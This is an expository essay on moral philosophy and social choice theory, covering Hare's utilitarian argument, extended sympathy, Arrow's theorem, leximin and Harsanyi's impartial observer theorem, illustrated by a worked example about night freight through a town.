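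Bernard Williams, who had been Hare's pupil, attacked this division in *Hare and Critics* (Seanor and Fotion 1988), a volume of thirteen essays on Hare's book with his replies. Williams argued that moral feelings are a way of seeing a situation, so a sheriff can't see the execution as unthinkable while also regarding his own horror as a device for satisfying as many preferences as possible. Hare had anticipated the objection. He wrote that a commander in battle can think at the same time about tactics, winning, and the principles of war he learned in training. Williams seems to have the stronger argument, because the commander will drop a principle as soon as it stops helping him win, and Hare wanted moral principles to have a stronger hold. He expected people to feel compunction even when they were right to break one.

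### Knowing a preference and sharing it

Conditional reflection is most plausible for suffering. Suppose someone is maltreating a man who hates it, and I learn that I'm about to be put in his situation, with his aversion. Hare says I will now have the same aversion to its happening to me. If I claimed to know just what it was like for him but didn't mind the prospect, people would doubt that I knew. Hare's explanation is that the word "I" is partly prescriptive, so thinking of someone as me already means siding with his wishes.

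A sadist's preference is a harder test of the premise. Rabinowicz observes that I can know perfectly well that if I were a sadist, I would enjoy hurting people and want to do it, and still not want my sadistic self to get his way. Similarly, a woman may know exactly how badly she would want another drink if she became an alcoholic, and for that reason ask her friends to refuse her one. Rabinowicz concludes that the premise needs qualifying, and that it might be better to treat it as a condition on ideally self-confident people than as a truth about concepts.

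One of Hare's two possible responses was to filter the preferences. Following Richard Brandt, he held that a rational person seeks to satisfy the preferences she would have after full exposure to logic and the facts, a process Brandt called cognitive psychotherapy. This would remove any cruel preferences that rest on a mistake, but a well-informed sadist may still have others. The filter also makes conditional reflection harder to believe. Knowing a man's actual suffering could plausibly make me averse to it, but it is much less plausible that I would acquire the preferences he *would* have had after cognitive psychotherapy. Daskal also worries about combining the filter with conditional reflection, and defends a restricted version of Hare's argument that doesn't reach utilitarianism on its own.

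The other response was to include the sadist's preference and expect the victim's to outweigh it. Hare was inclined to give weight to all preferences, whereas John Harsanyi, who wrote about malevolent preferences in *Hare and Critics*, wanted to exclude these. If the victim's aversion has a strength of 10 and each sadist's desire has a strength of 2, the victim's preference outweighs that of one sadist but not those of six. Hare could reply that this hardly ever happens and that an archangel would bring people up to detest cruelty regardless. But that reply is about how to behave, and doesn't explain why a decent person who understands a sadist must want anything on his behalf.

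By 1981 Hare also believed he had an answer to the fanatic. He now held that an ideal is a preference about how everyone should act, and that it gets no extra weight for being high-minded. A man who wants debtors imprisoned has to take on their aversion to prison at full strength and see whether his ideal is stronger. Hare thought it possible, but improbable, that the man would still prefer prison for himself.

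The fanatic can reply that he knows perfectly well how debtors feel but sides against their preference, as the woman sides against her desire for a drink. Hare must answer that the fanatic doesn't *fully* know. But if "fully knowing" a preference includes siding with it by definition, then no evidence of how well the fanatic understands debtors could count in his favour, and he could ask why a moral judge needs to know people in that special sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a related doubt. Napoleon badly wanted to win at Waterloo, but if my being Napoleon is a real possibility, it is hard to see how logic could dictate my attitude to what happens in that case.

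A judge also can't take on every preference by imagining it. Hare wrote that I haven't fully represented someone's situation unless I feel his preference as intensely as he does. But at any given moment people have many desires they don't feel, and some desires concern things they will never experience, such as what their neighbours eat or do in bed. Imagination can't reproduce the intensity of a desire that its owner doesn't feel. So the premise holds up fairly well for Chandra's sleepless nights but badly for preferences in general, which Hare needed it to cover.

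### Wishes about different situations

Even if conditional reflection is true, the last step of the argument has a gap, which G. F. Schueler pointed out in 1984 and Ingmar Persson in 1989. Ana wants the freight in the actual situation, where she is Ana, and wants it stopped in a hypothetical situation, where she is Chandra. These wishes don't conflict, because they are about different situations. If she lets the lorries in, she satisfies the first wish without frustrating the second. The motorist who moves his own bicycle, by contrast, has conflicting wishes, because both inconveniences fall on him in the same situation.

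Hare can reply that Ana wants a moral judgment, so universalizability requires her to prescribe the same policy for all the situations. She still needs a way to get from three different wishes to one prescription. Rabinowicz takes Hare's method to be trial and error, in which Ana extends one of her wishes to the other situations and checks whether it is stronger than the wish already there. With two people the stronger preference wins, as a utilitarian would want, but with three the method goes wrong because it never adds the weaker wishes together. Chandra's 0.76 beats Ana's 0.60 in one situation and Ben's 0.30 in the other, so the method recommends quiet nights, although the sum favours the freight.

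Persson suggested that Ana pretend not to know which of the three people she is and treat each possibility as equally likely. This gives the utilitarian answer, but it is Harsanyi's device, and Hare wanted to keep make-believe out of moral reasoning. Rabinowicz sympathizes with Hare because, he says, if we only pretend to accept the premises, we won't really accept the conclusion.

In a 1996 paper, Rabinowicz and Bertil Strömberg proposed that Ana should revise her wishes as little as possible. She starts with the list (0.60, 0.30, −0.76) and looks for the closest uniform list (*x*, *x*, *x*). If she measures distance in the ordinary geometrical way, by squaring the three differences, adding them and taking the square root, the closest *x* is the average of the three numbers. Here that is 0.14 ÷ 3, or about 0.05, so her revised wishes favour the freight, in agreement with utilitarianism.

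But other ways of measuring distance give different answers. If Ana adds up the differences without squaring them, the best *x* is the middle value, 0.30, and it would still be 0.30 if Chandra's loss were ten times as large. If she minimizes the largest single difference, the best *x* is −0.08, and the town gets its quiet nights. Rabinowicz admits that he can't say why the squared measure should be the right one. He finds the measure particularly odd because squaring gives extra weight to large departures from anyone's preference, which looks like a concern for fairness that utilitarians aren't supposed to have.

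He prefers a suggestion by Daniel Elstein, in which Ana extends all three wishes to all three situations at once, treating each wish as one consideration among others. Every situation then contains the same conflict, and balancing the wishes gives +0.14 in each. But he can't explain why Ana should turn each wish into a universal consideration before she reaches any verdict.

Zeno Vendler tried to remove the problem altogether. In *Hare and Critics*, he argued that when Ana imagines being Chandra, she is imagining the same situation from another perspective, so the wishes do conflict. Hare rejected this solution, insisting that a world in which he was Napoleon would be a different world. He even allowed that one could consider being a stove, though only idly, since nothing that happens to a stove could matter to one. Rabinowicz thinks that accepting Vendler's solution would force Hare to give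 up his second premise. Conditional reflection relies on Ana's concern for herself, and if only a perspective moves to Chandra's position, it isn't clear that Ana herself is there to be concerned about.

Nagel thinks Hare's analysis of moral words tacitly relies on the moral intuition that I shouldn't put my own lesser good before someone else's greater good. Nagel finds this intuition respectable, but people who reject it aren't misusing the word "ought". The attempts to repair Hare's argument support Nagel's view. Each reaches the sum only by adding something that Hare can't derive from the meaning of "ought", whether that is an equal chance, a particular measure of distance or an unexplained step.

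### Living every life in turn

An older device makes the conflict real from the start. In *An Analysis of Knowledge and Valuation* (1946), the American philosopher C. I. Lewis proposed that we assess what is good for several people as if one person had to live all their lives, one after another. Whoever chooses the road policy will be Ana, then Ben, then Chandra, under the same policy each time. Over the three lives, she gets 0.90 + 0.80 + 0.04 = 1.74 from the freight and 0.30 + 0.50 + 0.80 = 1.60 from quiet nights. The difference is again 0.14.

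Lewis's chooser expects to live all three lives, so ordinary prudence gives her a reason to care about each, and she doesn't have to acquire present wishes about hypothetical cases. Her attitude to risk doesn't matter either, because she isn't gambling. The device also changes what counts. Cheops wanted a grand funeral, and if Hare gives weight to all preferences, he must give some to that one. But someone who was going to live Cheops's life would die before the funeral and never experience it.

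Nobody is going to live three lives, so this is as imaginary as Persson's pretence of ignorance. The imagined chooser has bad years as Chandra but also good years as Ana, and she may think the good years make up for the bad. The actual Chandra gets no such compensation, and *Separateness of Persons* describes this lack as the usual ground for objecting to such trades. Even the imagined chooser might not want to maximize the total across her lives. Nagel notes that maximizing expected satisfaction may not be the right choice even for an individual. A woman who knew that she would spend one of her three lives at 0.04 could reasonably give up 0.14 of the total to avoid it.

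## Extended sympathy and what it allows a society to decide

Hare's archangel and Lewis's chooser both need to know how *much* better a life goes under one policy than under another. Few people at the town meeting could say that about anyone but themselves, though they might well agree that it is better to be Ana with quiet nights than Chandra with night freight. That is a judgment of extended sympathy, and in the 1960s and 1970s several economists and philosophers worked out what a society could decide using only such judgments.

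### An ordering of positions

The pair (*x*, *j*) stands for being in social state *x* in the position of person *j*. An *extended preference* is an ordering of all such pairs. For any two pairs, it ranks one above the other or ranks them as equal. If pair A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.

Two policies and three people make six pairs. The observer who filled in the table for the night road ranked (N, Ana) first, (N, Ben) and (Q, Chandra) tied for second, then (Q, Ben), (Q, Ana) and finally (N, Chandra). He could have done this without using numbers. But he couldn't have got the whole order from the three people's own preferences, because those only rank pairs that contain the same person.

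Arrow left comparisons between people out of *Social Choice and Individual Values* (1951), the book that founded modern social choice theory, and discussed extended sympathy only briefly in the 1963 second edition. The philosopher Patrick Suppes had already circulated a formal theory of it in a technical report, *Two Formal Models for Moral Principles* (1957). The economist Amartya Sen developed the idea in *Collective Choice and Social Welfare* (1970), and Serge-Christophe Kolm defended such comparisons in *Justice et équité* (1972). Arrow (2014), in *La simpatía extendida y la posibilidad de la elección social*, the Spanish translation of a 1978 paper, explained what these judgments make possible and asked whether anyone can make them.

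### Suppes's principle

Suppes wanted a test of justice that ignores who gets what. In *Some Formal Models of Grading Principles* (1966), he holds that a man should think it better for a neighbour of equal economic status to receive $1,000 than for himself to receive $50. Suppose the man has to choose between these options, and whoever doesn't receive the money gets nothing. Each option is better for one of them and worse for the other. But if we match the neighbour's $1,000 with the man's $50, and the man's nothing with the neighbour's nothing, the $1,000 option is better in one comparison and no worse in the other, so Suppes calls it *more just*. In general, one option is more just than another if its positions can be matched one to one with the other's so that none is worse and at least one is better.

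The test often cannot rank two options. Suppes imagines an arbitrator who ranks four trips in the order Hawaii, Florida, New York, Chicago. He can send one person to Hawaii and the other to Chicago, or one to New York and the other to Florida. The first option includes the best trip but also the worst, so the test ranks neither option as more just. The night road is a similar case. With the freight, Chandra is worse off than anyone would be under quiet nights, and Ana is better off than anyone would be.

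Suppes also derived rules of conduct from his test. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two suspects does better by confessing, whatever the other does, but both do better if both stay silent than if both confess. Under his rule, both stay silent. He also constructed a game in which following the same rule gives one player the best of seven results and the other the worst, while acting from self-interest would give both a middling one. He admitted that the middling outcome seems fairer.

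### Pork, beef and whose convictions count

Nothing so far stops an observer from ranking other people's positions by his own tastes. Sen's case of a devout Muslim and a devout Hindu, who may be given pork or beef, shows the danger, and adding portion sizes makes it plainer. Suppose menu A gives the Muslim a large plate of pork and the Hindu a large plate of beef, while menu B gives the Muslim a small plate of beef and the Hindu a small plate of pork. Both men want menu B. The Muslim then ranks the four positions by imagining himself, with his own convictions, in front of each plate. He puts the large beef first, then the small beef, the large pork and the small pork. Menu A contains the large beef and the large pork, so by Suppes's test it is more just than menu B. The Hindu ranks the pork plates first, but the test gives him the same result. Both therefore judge menu A more just, although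 neither can eat the meal it gives him.

The *acceptance principle*, which Mongin calls Consideration of Others, rules this out. It requires an observer who compares two states for one person to follow that person's own preference, so if *j* prefers *x* to *y*, the observer must rank (*x*, *j*) above (*y*, *j*). The Muslim must then rank (B, Hindu) above (A, Hindu), just as he ranks (B, Muslim) above (A, Muslim), so menu B is more just by Suppes's test. Once observers accept the principle, the test can't contradict a preference that everybody shares.

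Mongin observes that the assumption that people can rank positions is light if a position is only an outward circumstance, such as a place in the income distribution, and heavy if it includes everything about the person's inner life. The two dinners show that a position must include more than outward circumstances, because a plate of beef is a different thing to each diner.

But the heavy reading requires a difficult comparison. The Muslim can use the acceptance principle to conclude that the Hindu is better off with pork than with beef, but not to decide whether the Hindu with pork is better off than he himself is with beef. To decide that, he has to compare living by his own faith with living by another. *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons* suggests that he rank the lives out of care and concern for the people living them, since he can't fully identify with someone whose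 attributes he couldn't acquire without ceasing to be himself.

Some convictions may also not count as part of a person's position. Arrow distinguishes between the satisfaction people get from the parts of a state that concern them and their opinion of whether the state is just. He works with their satisfaction, because a search for a theory of justice shouldn't start by assuming that everyone already has one. On this view the Hindu's aversion to eating beef counts, but his opinion that nobody should eat it doesn't. People also sometimes prefer what is bad for them. Blackorby and Bossert don't assume that preferences match well-being, but an observer who follows the acceptance principle has to proceed as if they did. That assumption seems right when someone is choosing dinner, but more doubtful when a smoker wants another cigarette.

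### Why orderings alone are not enough

Arrow's theorem explains why economists wanted comparisons between people at all. The question behind it, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) describes it, is which procedures can turn people's preferences among some alternatives into a collective ordering from better to worse. Roberts (2006), in *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach*, lists Arrow's four conditions:

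- The procedure yields an ordering whatever preferences people have.
- If everyone prefers *x* to *y*, so does society. This is the Pareto condition.
- Society's ranking of *x* and *y* depends only on how people rank those two. This is the independence condition.
- There is no dictator, someone whose strict preferences society always follows.

Arrow proved that with three or more alternatives, no procedure meets all four. For example, suppose the town decides by majority vote and could also build a bypass (B). Ana prefers the freight, then quiet nights, then the bypass, which would take her customers away. Ben prefers the bypass, then the freight, then quiet nights. Chandra prefers quiet nights, then the bypass, then the freight. A majority prefers the freight to quiet nights, a majority prefers quiet nights to the bypass, and a majority prefers the bypass to the freight. These majority preferences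 form a cycle, so they don't produce an ordering.

Changing the voting rule doesn't help, because the problem is the limited information a rule can use. Independence requires the procedure to settle each pair of options separately, using only who is on which side. It can't take into account that Chandra cares more than Ben, or that she is worse off. It can only specify which groups of people get their way. Arrow's proof shows that these verdicts will contradict one another for some set of preferences unless one person always gets her way.

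Sen showed in 1970 that replacing the orderings with von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities doesn't help either. If nobody may compare one person's numbers with another's, we can rescale each person's numbers separately, so for any two options we can use only how each person ranks them.

Another way out is to give up independence, as the Borda rule does. It gives an option no points for being last on someone's list, one point for being next to last, and so on. With only two policies, the freight beats quiet nights by two points to one. If we add the bypass, all three options tie at three points. Independence forbids a third option from changing the result between the other two in this way. Baccelli (2022), in *Interpersonal Comparisons of What?*, reports that most social choice theorists now regard comparing people's welfare and relaxing independence as two separate escapes from the theorem. He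 thinks the contrast is exaggerated, because relaxing independence lets some comparisons between people back in. The Borda rule supports his view, since it treats one step down Ana's list as worth the same as one step down Chandra's.

### What comparisons of level add

Many more rules become possible if the procedure can use the observer's ordering of pairs, which shows who is better off than whom, but not by how much. Blackorby and Bossert report that if such a rule treats people anonymously, favours any change that makes everyone better off, and doesn't let tiny changes in utility cause sudden reversals, it must compare states by the utility of whoever holds one fixed rank in the distribution. That rank may be the worst-off, the best-off, or one in between.

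For the night road, the three people's levels, from best to worst, are 0.90, 0.80 and 0.04 with the freight, and 0.80, 0.50 and 0.30 with quiet nights. A rule based only on the best-off person's level, or only on the middle person's, chooses the freight, while a rule based only on the worst-off person's level chooses quiet nights.

Arrow sketches why level comparisons force such a stark choice. Suppose Dora has less than Emil, and a tax would raise her from 2 to 3 while lowering him from 9 to 7. The procedure may use only the order of these four numbers. But the order would be the same if the tax raised Dora from 2 to 2.01 and lowered Emil from 900 to 7. So the rule has to give the same verdict in both cases, and in every other case where the worse-off person gains, the better-off person loses, and their ranks stay the same. It has to side always with the worse-off or always with the better-off.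 (It could call every such case a tie, but ties of this kind soon conflict with the requirement to approve changes that help someone and hurt nobody.)

*Leximin* favours the state whose worst-off person is better off. If the worst-off people in the two states are equally well off, it compares the next worst-off, and so on up. In a society of at least three people, leximin is the only rule that uses nothing but levels, treats people anonymously, and meets three further conditions. It must rank one state above another if somebody is better off in it and nobody is worse off. Its ranking must not depend on the levels of people whom the choice doesn't affect. And in at least one case where everyone else is worse off than one person and disagrees with him, it must not rank his preferred state higher.

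The last condition, *minimal equity*, is the only one that rules out always siding with the best-off, even though it looks too weak to object to. Arrow pointed out that we could just as easily require that the best-off person prevail at least once, and that this would lead to the opposite rule, since the other conditions treat top and bottom symmetrically. So the theorem relies on a premise that favors the worst-off. It shows that if we can compare only levels, giving the worst-off any priority over the best-off means giving them absolute priority.

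### Leximin on the night road

The worst-off person is Chandra under night freight, at 0.04, and Ana under quiet nights, at 0.30. Chandra's position is the worse of the two, so leximin selects quiet nights. Reaching this verdict requires only identifying the worst-off person under each policy and comparing their positions, which the people at the meeting could do without any numbers.

Arrow was not content with leximin, because he thought society should accept a small enough loss to the worst-off if everyone else gains enough. Suppose the town finds a third policy that puts two of the three people at 0.95 and the last at 0.299. Leximin still chooses quiet nights, because 0.30 is more than 0.299. If the last person were at 0.300 instead, the worst-off would be tied, and leximin would choose the new policy because the next worst-off person does better under it. But no rule satisfies both the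 conditions for leximin and a continuity requirement that would allow such trade-offs.

His practical example was saving for future generations. We expect them to be better off than we are, so a rule that gives priority to the worst-off would require us to save nothing for them. Yet most people think some saving is worthwhile if our descendants gain more than we lose. Weighing their gain against our loss requires a unit comparison, which an ordering of levels doesn't provide.

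### What adding up needs

Adding up people's gains and losses requires a common unit, but it doesn't require comparing their levels. If we add 10 to both of Chandra's numbers, as we did with Dora's, her loss stays the same, so the total still favours the freight. But leximin switches to the freight, because the worst-off person under the freight is now Ben, at 0.80, rather than Chandra. If we instead double Chandra's original numbers, her loss becomes 1.52 and the total favours quiet nights.

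Taking the square root of all six numbers in the table doesn't change their order, so leximin gives the same result. But the totals become about 2.04 for the freight and 2.15 for quiet nights, so quiet nights now has the larger total. Someone who knows only levels has no reason to prefer the original numbers to their square roots, and so can't say which option has the larger total.

The unit has to be fairly exact as well. Chandra's loss is 0.76, and the combined gains are 0.90. If the observer might have underestimated her unit by a fifth, her loss could be as large as 0.91, and he can't say which policy has the larger total. Sen proposed that when units are uncertain, we rank two options only if every acceptable choice of units gives the same answer. Some cases pass this test. In Sen's example, which Roberts quotes, we can accept that Nero gained less from the burning of Rome than all the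 other Romans together lost, without knowing how to measure either.

Even knowing the *order* of people's gains and losses isn't enough to tell which option has the larger total. Chandra loses more than Ana gains, and Ana gains more than Ben. That order would be the same if Ana gained 0.20 and Ben 0.10, but quiet nights would then have the larger total. Roberts proves that if a rule may use only the order of gains and losses between the two options being compared, and must meet conditions like Arrow's, it must give equal weight to two people and none to anyone else. He remarks that in a society of millions this is hardly an improvement on a dictator.

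Utilitarians avoid this problem by looking at other options. Suppose adding longer opening hours to the freight would improve Ana's life as much as the freight improves Ben's. Then Ana's gain from both changes equals her gain from the freight plus Ben's, which is 0.90, and the observer only needs to judge whether Ana's combined gain is larger than Chandra's loss. Roberts notes that few people realize how much the usual theory relies on this. The theory applies its independence condition to finished utility numbers, which may already contain information about options that are not under consideration.

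The table below shows which rules remain possible with each kind of information if they must also meet conditions like Arrow's and, where possible, treat people anonymously. It draws on the results in Blackorby and Bossert and in Roberts.

| What the observer can compare between people | Rules that remain | Verdict on the night road |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | One person dictates | Whatever that person prefers |
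| Levels | Following one rank; leximin | Quiet nights if the worst-off decide, otherwise freight |
| Gains and losses | Adding up | Freight |
| Levels, gains and losses | Adding up; leximin | Freight or quiet nights |
| All of these, with a common zero | Also sums that give the badly off extra weight | Freight or quiet nights |

The fourth row assumes at least three people, minimal equity and indifference to those whom the choice doesn't affect. Even with these assumptions, the observer can't become more averse to inequality as it grows. Roberts gives the example of two people for whom (10, 10) is exactly as good as (8, 14). Because only relative differences are meaningful on such a scale, (10, 10) must also be exactly as good as (9, 12) and (6, 18). Someone who would accept the small inequality but not the large one needs a fixed point on the scale, such as a level at which life is barely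 tolerable.

### Arrow's doubts

Arrow thought these results showed that level comparisons might not be enough to capture our ideas of justice, but he also wondered whether even these comparisons were too much to assume. He defended them as hypothetical choices. A sick person can prefer being well even if no cure exists, so a preference can make sense even when nobody can act on it. We can then count the capacity to enjoy wine as a good, along with the wine. If we list everything that affects a person's satisfaction, including inner qualities, everyone should rank the complete lists the same way, and we can compare two people by comparing their lists.

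He found two difficulties with this. The first is that if your satisfaction depends on an inner quality I lack, I don't have the experience to judge how it affects your satisfaction. My guess won't match your judgment, but his construction requires everyone's comparisons to agree. He said he couldn't articulate the second difficulty well and wasn't sure he would defend it. Reducing a person to a list of qualities seemed to him to deny her individuality, and he thought a feeling of this kind had made him reluctant to give up working with separate orderings.

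The mismatch between guesses matters more for the theory. If Ana's friends think she would be worse off with quiet nights than Chandra would be with the freight, and Chandra's friends think the reverse, the town can't apply leximin until somebody decides whose comparison to use. Each person now has an ordering of the six pairs, and the town has to combine these orderings into one, the kind of problem Arrow's theorem is about. If people's orderings can differ in any way, and the method of combining them has to meet Arrow's four conditions, one person's view of who is worse off must prevail over everyone else's. The economist Kotaro Suzumura, who re-examined extended sympathy in the 1990s, found that variants of Arrow's dictatorial result persist when the theory is reformulated for such comparisons. Harsanyi, who built his impartial observer on the same pairs, avoided the problem by assuming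 that all observers would rank the pairs alike.

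## Harsanyi's impartial observer theorem, premise by premise

A town can use an ordering of positions to find out who would be worst off, but not whether the total gains from night freight exceed the loss. Harsanyi got the missing information by letting his observer gamble on who he will be.

Harsanyi published the first version in 1953, in a two-page argument he wrote as a student in Sydney. Economists had recently begun to use von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities to explain how people take risks, and some denied that these numbers had any bearing on social welfare. According to *Harsanyi, John Charles*, a biographical encyclopedia entry, he wrote the note to refute them. His longer 1955 article, *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, begins by conceding that the old idea of welfare as a sum of measurable utilities had not survived the criticism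 of Vilfredo Pareto's followers. He wanted to restore the sum with a new argument. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, credit him with the first compelling arguments for adding up welfare, a step they think Mill, Sidgwick and Hare had taken for granted.

### Vickrey's chooser

Suppose a poor man proposes an income distribution that heavily favours the poor. Mongin and Pivato (2018) point out in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty* that nobody watching can tell whether he is being fair or helping himself. If he didn't know whether he was rich or poor, he couldn't tailor the proposal to benefit himself.

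William Vickrey used this idea in 1945, in one paragraph of a paper about measuring utility by people's reactions to risk. He imagined asking someone which of several economies he would like to join if he had "an equal chance of landing in the shoes of each member". In 1960 he used the idea again, this time with a prospective immigrant comparing communities without knowing what income he would have in any of them.

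If the members of economy *x* earn *x*₁, *x*₂, …, *x*ₙ, then joining it is a gamble *L*(*x*) with a 1/*n* chance of each income. A chooser *i* who follows expected utility theory values the gamble at the average of his own utilities for the incomes:

*v*ᵢ(*L*(*x*)) = (1/*n*) [*v*ᵢ(*x*₁) + … + *v*ᵢ(*x*ₙ)].

For example, suppose that in one economy two people earn 100 and a third earns 4, while in another all three earn 64. Two choosers each decide which economy to join without knowing which income they will get. The average income is higher in the first economy, at 68. But a cautious chooser whose utility is the square root of his income values the first at (10 + 10 + 2) ÷ 3, or about 7.3, and the second at 8, so he joins the second. A chooser who enjoys risk, and whose utility is the square of his income, values them at 6,672 and 4,096, so he joins the first.

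Vickrey's argument gives a single formula for everybody only if all choosers have the same attitude to risk. Prasanta Pattanaik objected in 1968 that people's attitudes to risk differ, and Mongin sees no reason why they shouldn't. Choosers with different attitudes still agree in one special case, when the only question is how to divide a fixed total income and all of them are averse to risk, because each then wants equal shares. Mongin suspects that this case helped keep Vickrey from noticing the problem.

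Vickrey's chooser also keeps his other tastes, which causes the same trouble as in Sen's case of the two dinners. Hammond (2013), in *Extending the Original Position*, imagines a cricket enthusiast and a baseball fanatic who will go to a match together. The cricket enthusiast can pretend not to know which of the two he is and still choose cricket, because with his own tastes he would enjoy it in either position. Hammond writes that he ought to consider the prospect of *becoming* the cricket lover at a baseball game, or the baseball fan who has to face "the unfathomable mysteries of cricket".

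### Taking on everyone's tastes

Harsanyi's 1953 note doesn't make clear whether his observer keeps his own tastes. In a footnote to the 1955 article, he wrote that the observer should judge a position "in terms of the attitudes and tastes of the individual actually holding this position". He stated the requirement fully in a 1977 book. In the meantime, the philosopher John Rawls had published his "veil of ignorance", behind which people choose principles of justice without knowing who they are. Mongin and Pivato think this may have influenced Harsanyi.

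A position now includes psychology as well as circumstances. In his dictionary entry *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (2008), Harsanyi writes the utility of a position as *V*(*A*, *R*), where *A* is a person's resources and *R* lists the psychological characteristics, shaped by genes, education and experience, that explain their tastes. For the cricket lover at the baseball game, the ticket is part of *A* and the boredom comes from *R*.

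This makes the observer fairer but harder to understand. Mongin and Pivato compare ignoring all one's preferences to giving up one's personal identity, which would leave it unclear who is making the judgment. If the observer has entirely become Chandra, he can't also be comparing her life with Ben's.

Mongin finds a solution in Harsanyi's 1977 book that doesn't require the observer to become Chandra. The observer instead compares living beside the road, subject to whatever causes gave Chandra her preferences, with driving a lorry, subject to whatever causes gave Ben his. He uses psychological laws to work out how well each life would satisfy him under those influences, and the preference between the two prospects remains his own. As Harsanyi admitted, this assumes much more psychological knowledge than anyone has.

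### The four premises

Harsanyi's own statements of the argument leave some of its assumptions implicit, so it is easier to follow Mongin's reconstruction.

 In it, each person has three rankings:

- *j*'s personal ranking *P*ⱼ puts social states in the order *j* likes them.
- Observer *i*'s extended ranking *E*ᵢ covers the pairs (*x*, *j*) and gambles over those pairs.
- Observer *i*'s moral ranking *M*ᵢ puts social states in order from better to worse for society.

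I write *x* *P*ⱼ *y* for "*j* likes *x* at least as much as *y*", and use *E*ᵢ and *M*ᵢ in the same way. Any member of the society can act as the observer.

**Expected utility.** The observer's extended ranking satisfies the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. He can compare any two gambles, and his comparisons are transitive. If he prefers one gamble to another, he still prefers it after the same chance of a third gamble is mixed into both. No prize is so good or so bad that the tiniest chance of it outweighs everything else. His ranking can therefore be represented by a function *v*ᵢ, where the value of a gamble is the average of the values of its prizes, weighted by their probabilities.

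These gambles include many that no policy could offer, such as a 0.9 chance of being Ana with the freight and a 0.1 chance of being Chandra with quiet nights. They matter, as Hammond shows, because each person's own preferences don't determine the unit of his or her utility scale. If we multiplied Ana's and Ben's utilities by a tenth and left Chandra's alone, the totals would be 0.21 for the freight and 0.88 for quiet nights. With small enough multipliers for everybody else, we could make any one person a dictator. An observer who chooses between different chances of being Ana, Ben or Chandra has to decide how their lives compare, and his choices fix the multipliers.

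**Equal chance.** Let *L*(*x*) now be the gamble that gives each pair (*x*, 1), …, (*x*, *n*) a probability of 1/*n*. The observer's moral ranking of two states must match his extended ranking of the corresponding gambles:

*x* *M*ᵢ *y* if and only if *L*(*x*) *E*ᵢ *L*(*y*).

Harsanyi reasoned that an impersonal judgment is one made in "complete ignorance" of one's own position, and that someone with an equal chance of occupying each position would be in that state. Moving from ignorance to equal probabilities relies on the principle of insufficient reason, which is associated with the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace and has drawn objections for nearly as long as it has existed.

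**The acceptance principle.** The observer must follow *j*'s own preferences about *j*'s positions:

(*x*, *j*) *E*ᵢ (*y*, *j*) if and only if *x* *P*ⱼ *y*.

**Uniformity.** All observers have the same extended ranking. For any gambles *l* and *l*′ and any observers *i* and *h*,

*l* *E*ᵢ *l*′ if and only if *l* *E*ₕ *l*′.

Harsanyi didn't list this as a separate premise, because he thought it followed from the psychological laws behind *V*. The other three premises are enough if there is only one observer, and Mongin and Pivato state the theorem in that form. Harsanyi's 1977 exposition can give the impression that they are enough in general.

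### From the premises to an average

The proof is short. Expected utility gives the value of the equal-chance gamble for observer *i*:

*v*ᵢ(*L*(*x*)) = (1/*n*) [*v*ᵢ(*x*, 1) + … + *v*ᵢ(*x*, *n*)].

By the equal-chance premise, *i*'s moral ranking puts states in the same order as these values. We can therefore treat the value for state *x*, written *w*ᵢ(*x*), as *i*'s measure of how good *x* is for society.

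If we hold the person *j* fixed and vary only the state, the acceptance principle implies that *v*ᵢ(*x*, *j*) is higher than *v*ᵢ(*y*, *j*) exactly when *j* prefers *x* to *y*. So *v*ᵢ(·, *j*) is a utility function for *j*'s own preferences, and *w*ᵢ is an average of everyone's utilities. This average still depends on the observer *i*, since another observer might use different numbers for the same people.

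Uniformity removes this dependence. If all observers rank all gambles alike, one function *v* represents every observer's extended ranking. Writing *u*ⱼ(*x*) for *v*(*x*, *j*), we get

*w*(*x*) = (1/*n*) [*u*₁(*x*) + … + *u*ₙ(*x*)],

and every observer's moral ranking follows *w*.

Policies often have uncertain results, which the theorem can cover if we let *x* itself be a gamble over social states and apply the acceptance principle to such gambles too. Each *u*ⱼ is then a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility for *j*. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk use two people's tastes in fruit to show how the observer fits each person's scale onto his own, and the same method works for the road example.

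Suppose the town could also let lorries through until midnight. Ana finds this exactly as good as a gamble with a 0.7 chance of full night freight and a 0.3 chance of quiet nights. On a scale where quiet nights are 0 and night freight is 1, the midnight policy is worth 0.7 to her, and an observer imagining her position has to respect that. But he has put Ana's quiet nights at 0.30 and her freight at 0.90, so on his scale the midnight policy is worth

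0.7 × 0.90 + 0.3 × 0.30 = 0.72.

Ana's preferences place the midnight policy seven-tenths of the way up from quiet nights to freight, but the observer determines the values of those two endpoints.

### A one-in-three chance of being Chandra

We can now give the numbers in the night-road table a meaning. Let 1 be the value of an excellent life and 0 the value of a wretched one. Ana's 0.90 means that the observer is indifferent between being Ana with the freight for certain and a gamble with a 0.90 chance of the excellent life and a 0.10 chance of the wretched one. Chandra's 0.04 means that he is indifferent between being Chandra with the freight and a gamble with only a 0.04 chance of the excellent life and a 0.96 chance of the wretched one.

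If the town chooses the freight, the observer has a one-third chance of each position. He can replace each position with the gamble he finds equally good, which leaves him with an overall chance of the excellent life of

(0.90 + 0.80 + 0.04) ÷ 3 = 0.58.

With quiet nights, the chance is

(0.30 + 0.50 + 0.80) ÷ 3 ≈ 0.533.

He chooses the freight because it gives him the better chance. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk trace the adding up to the ordinary laws of probability, by which we multiply the chances along each route to an outcome and add the results.

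We can see what each premise contributes by changing one at a time.

| What changes | Freight | Quiet nights | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.580 | 0.533 | Freight |
| Expected utility: the observer looks only at the worst position | 0.040 | 0.300 | Quiet nights |
| Equal chance: he has a 0.4 chance of being Chandra and a 0.3 chance of being each of the others | 0.526 | 0.560 | Quiet nights |
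| Acceptance: he disapproves of late trading and swaps Ana's two numbers | 0.380 | 0.733 | Quiet nights |
| Uniformity: a second observer puts Chandra's quiet nights at 0.95 | 0.580 | 0.583 | Quiet nights |

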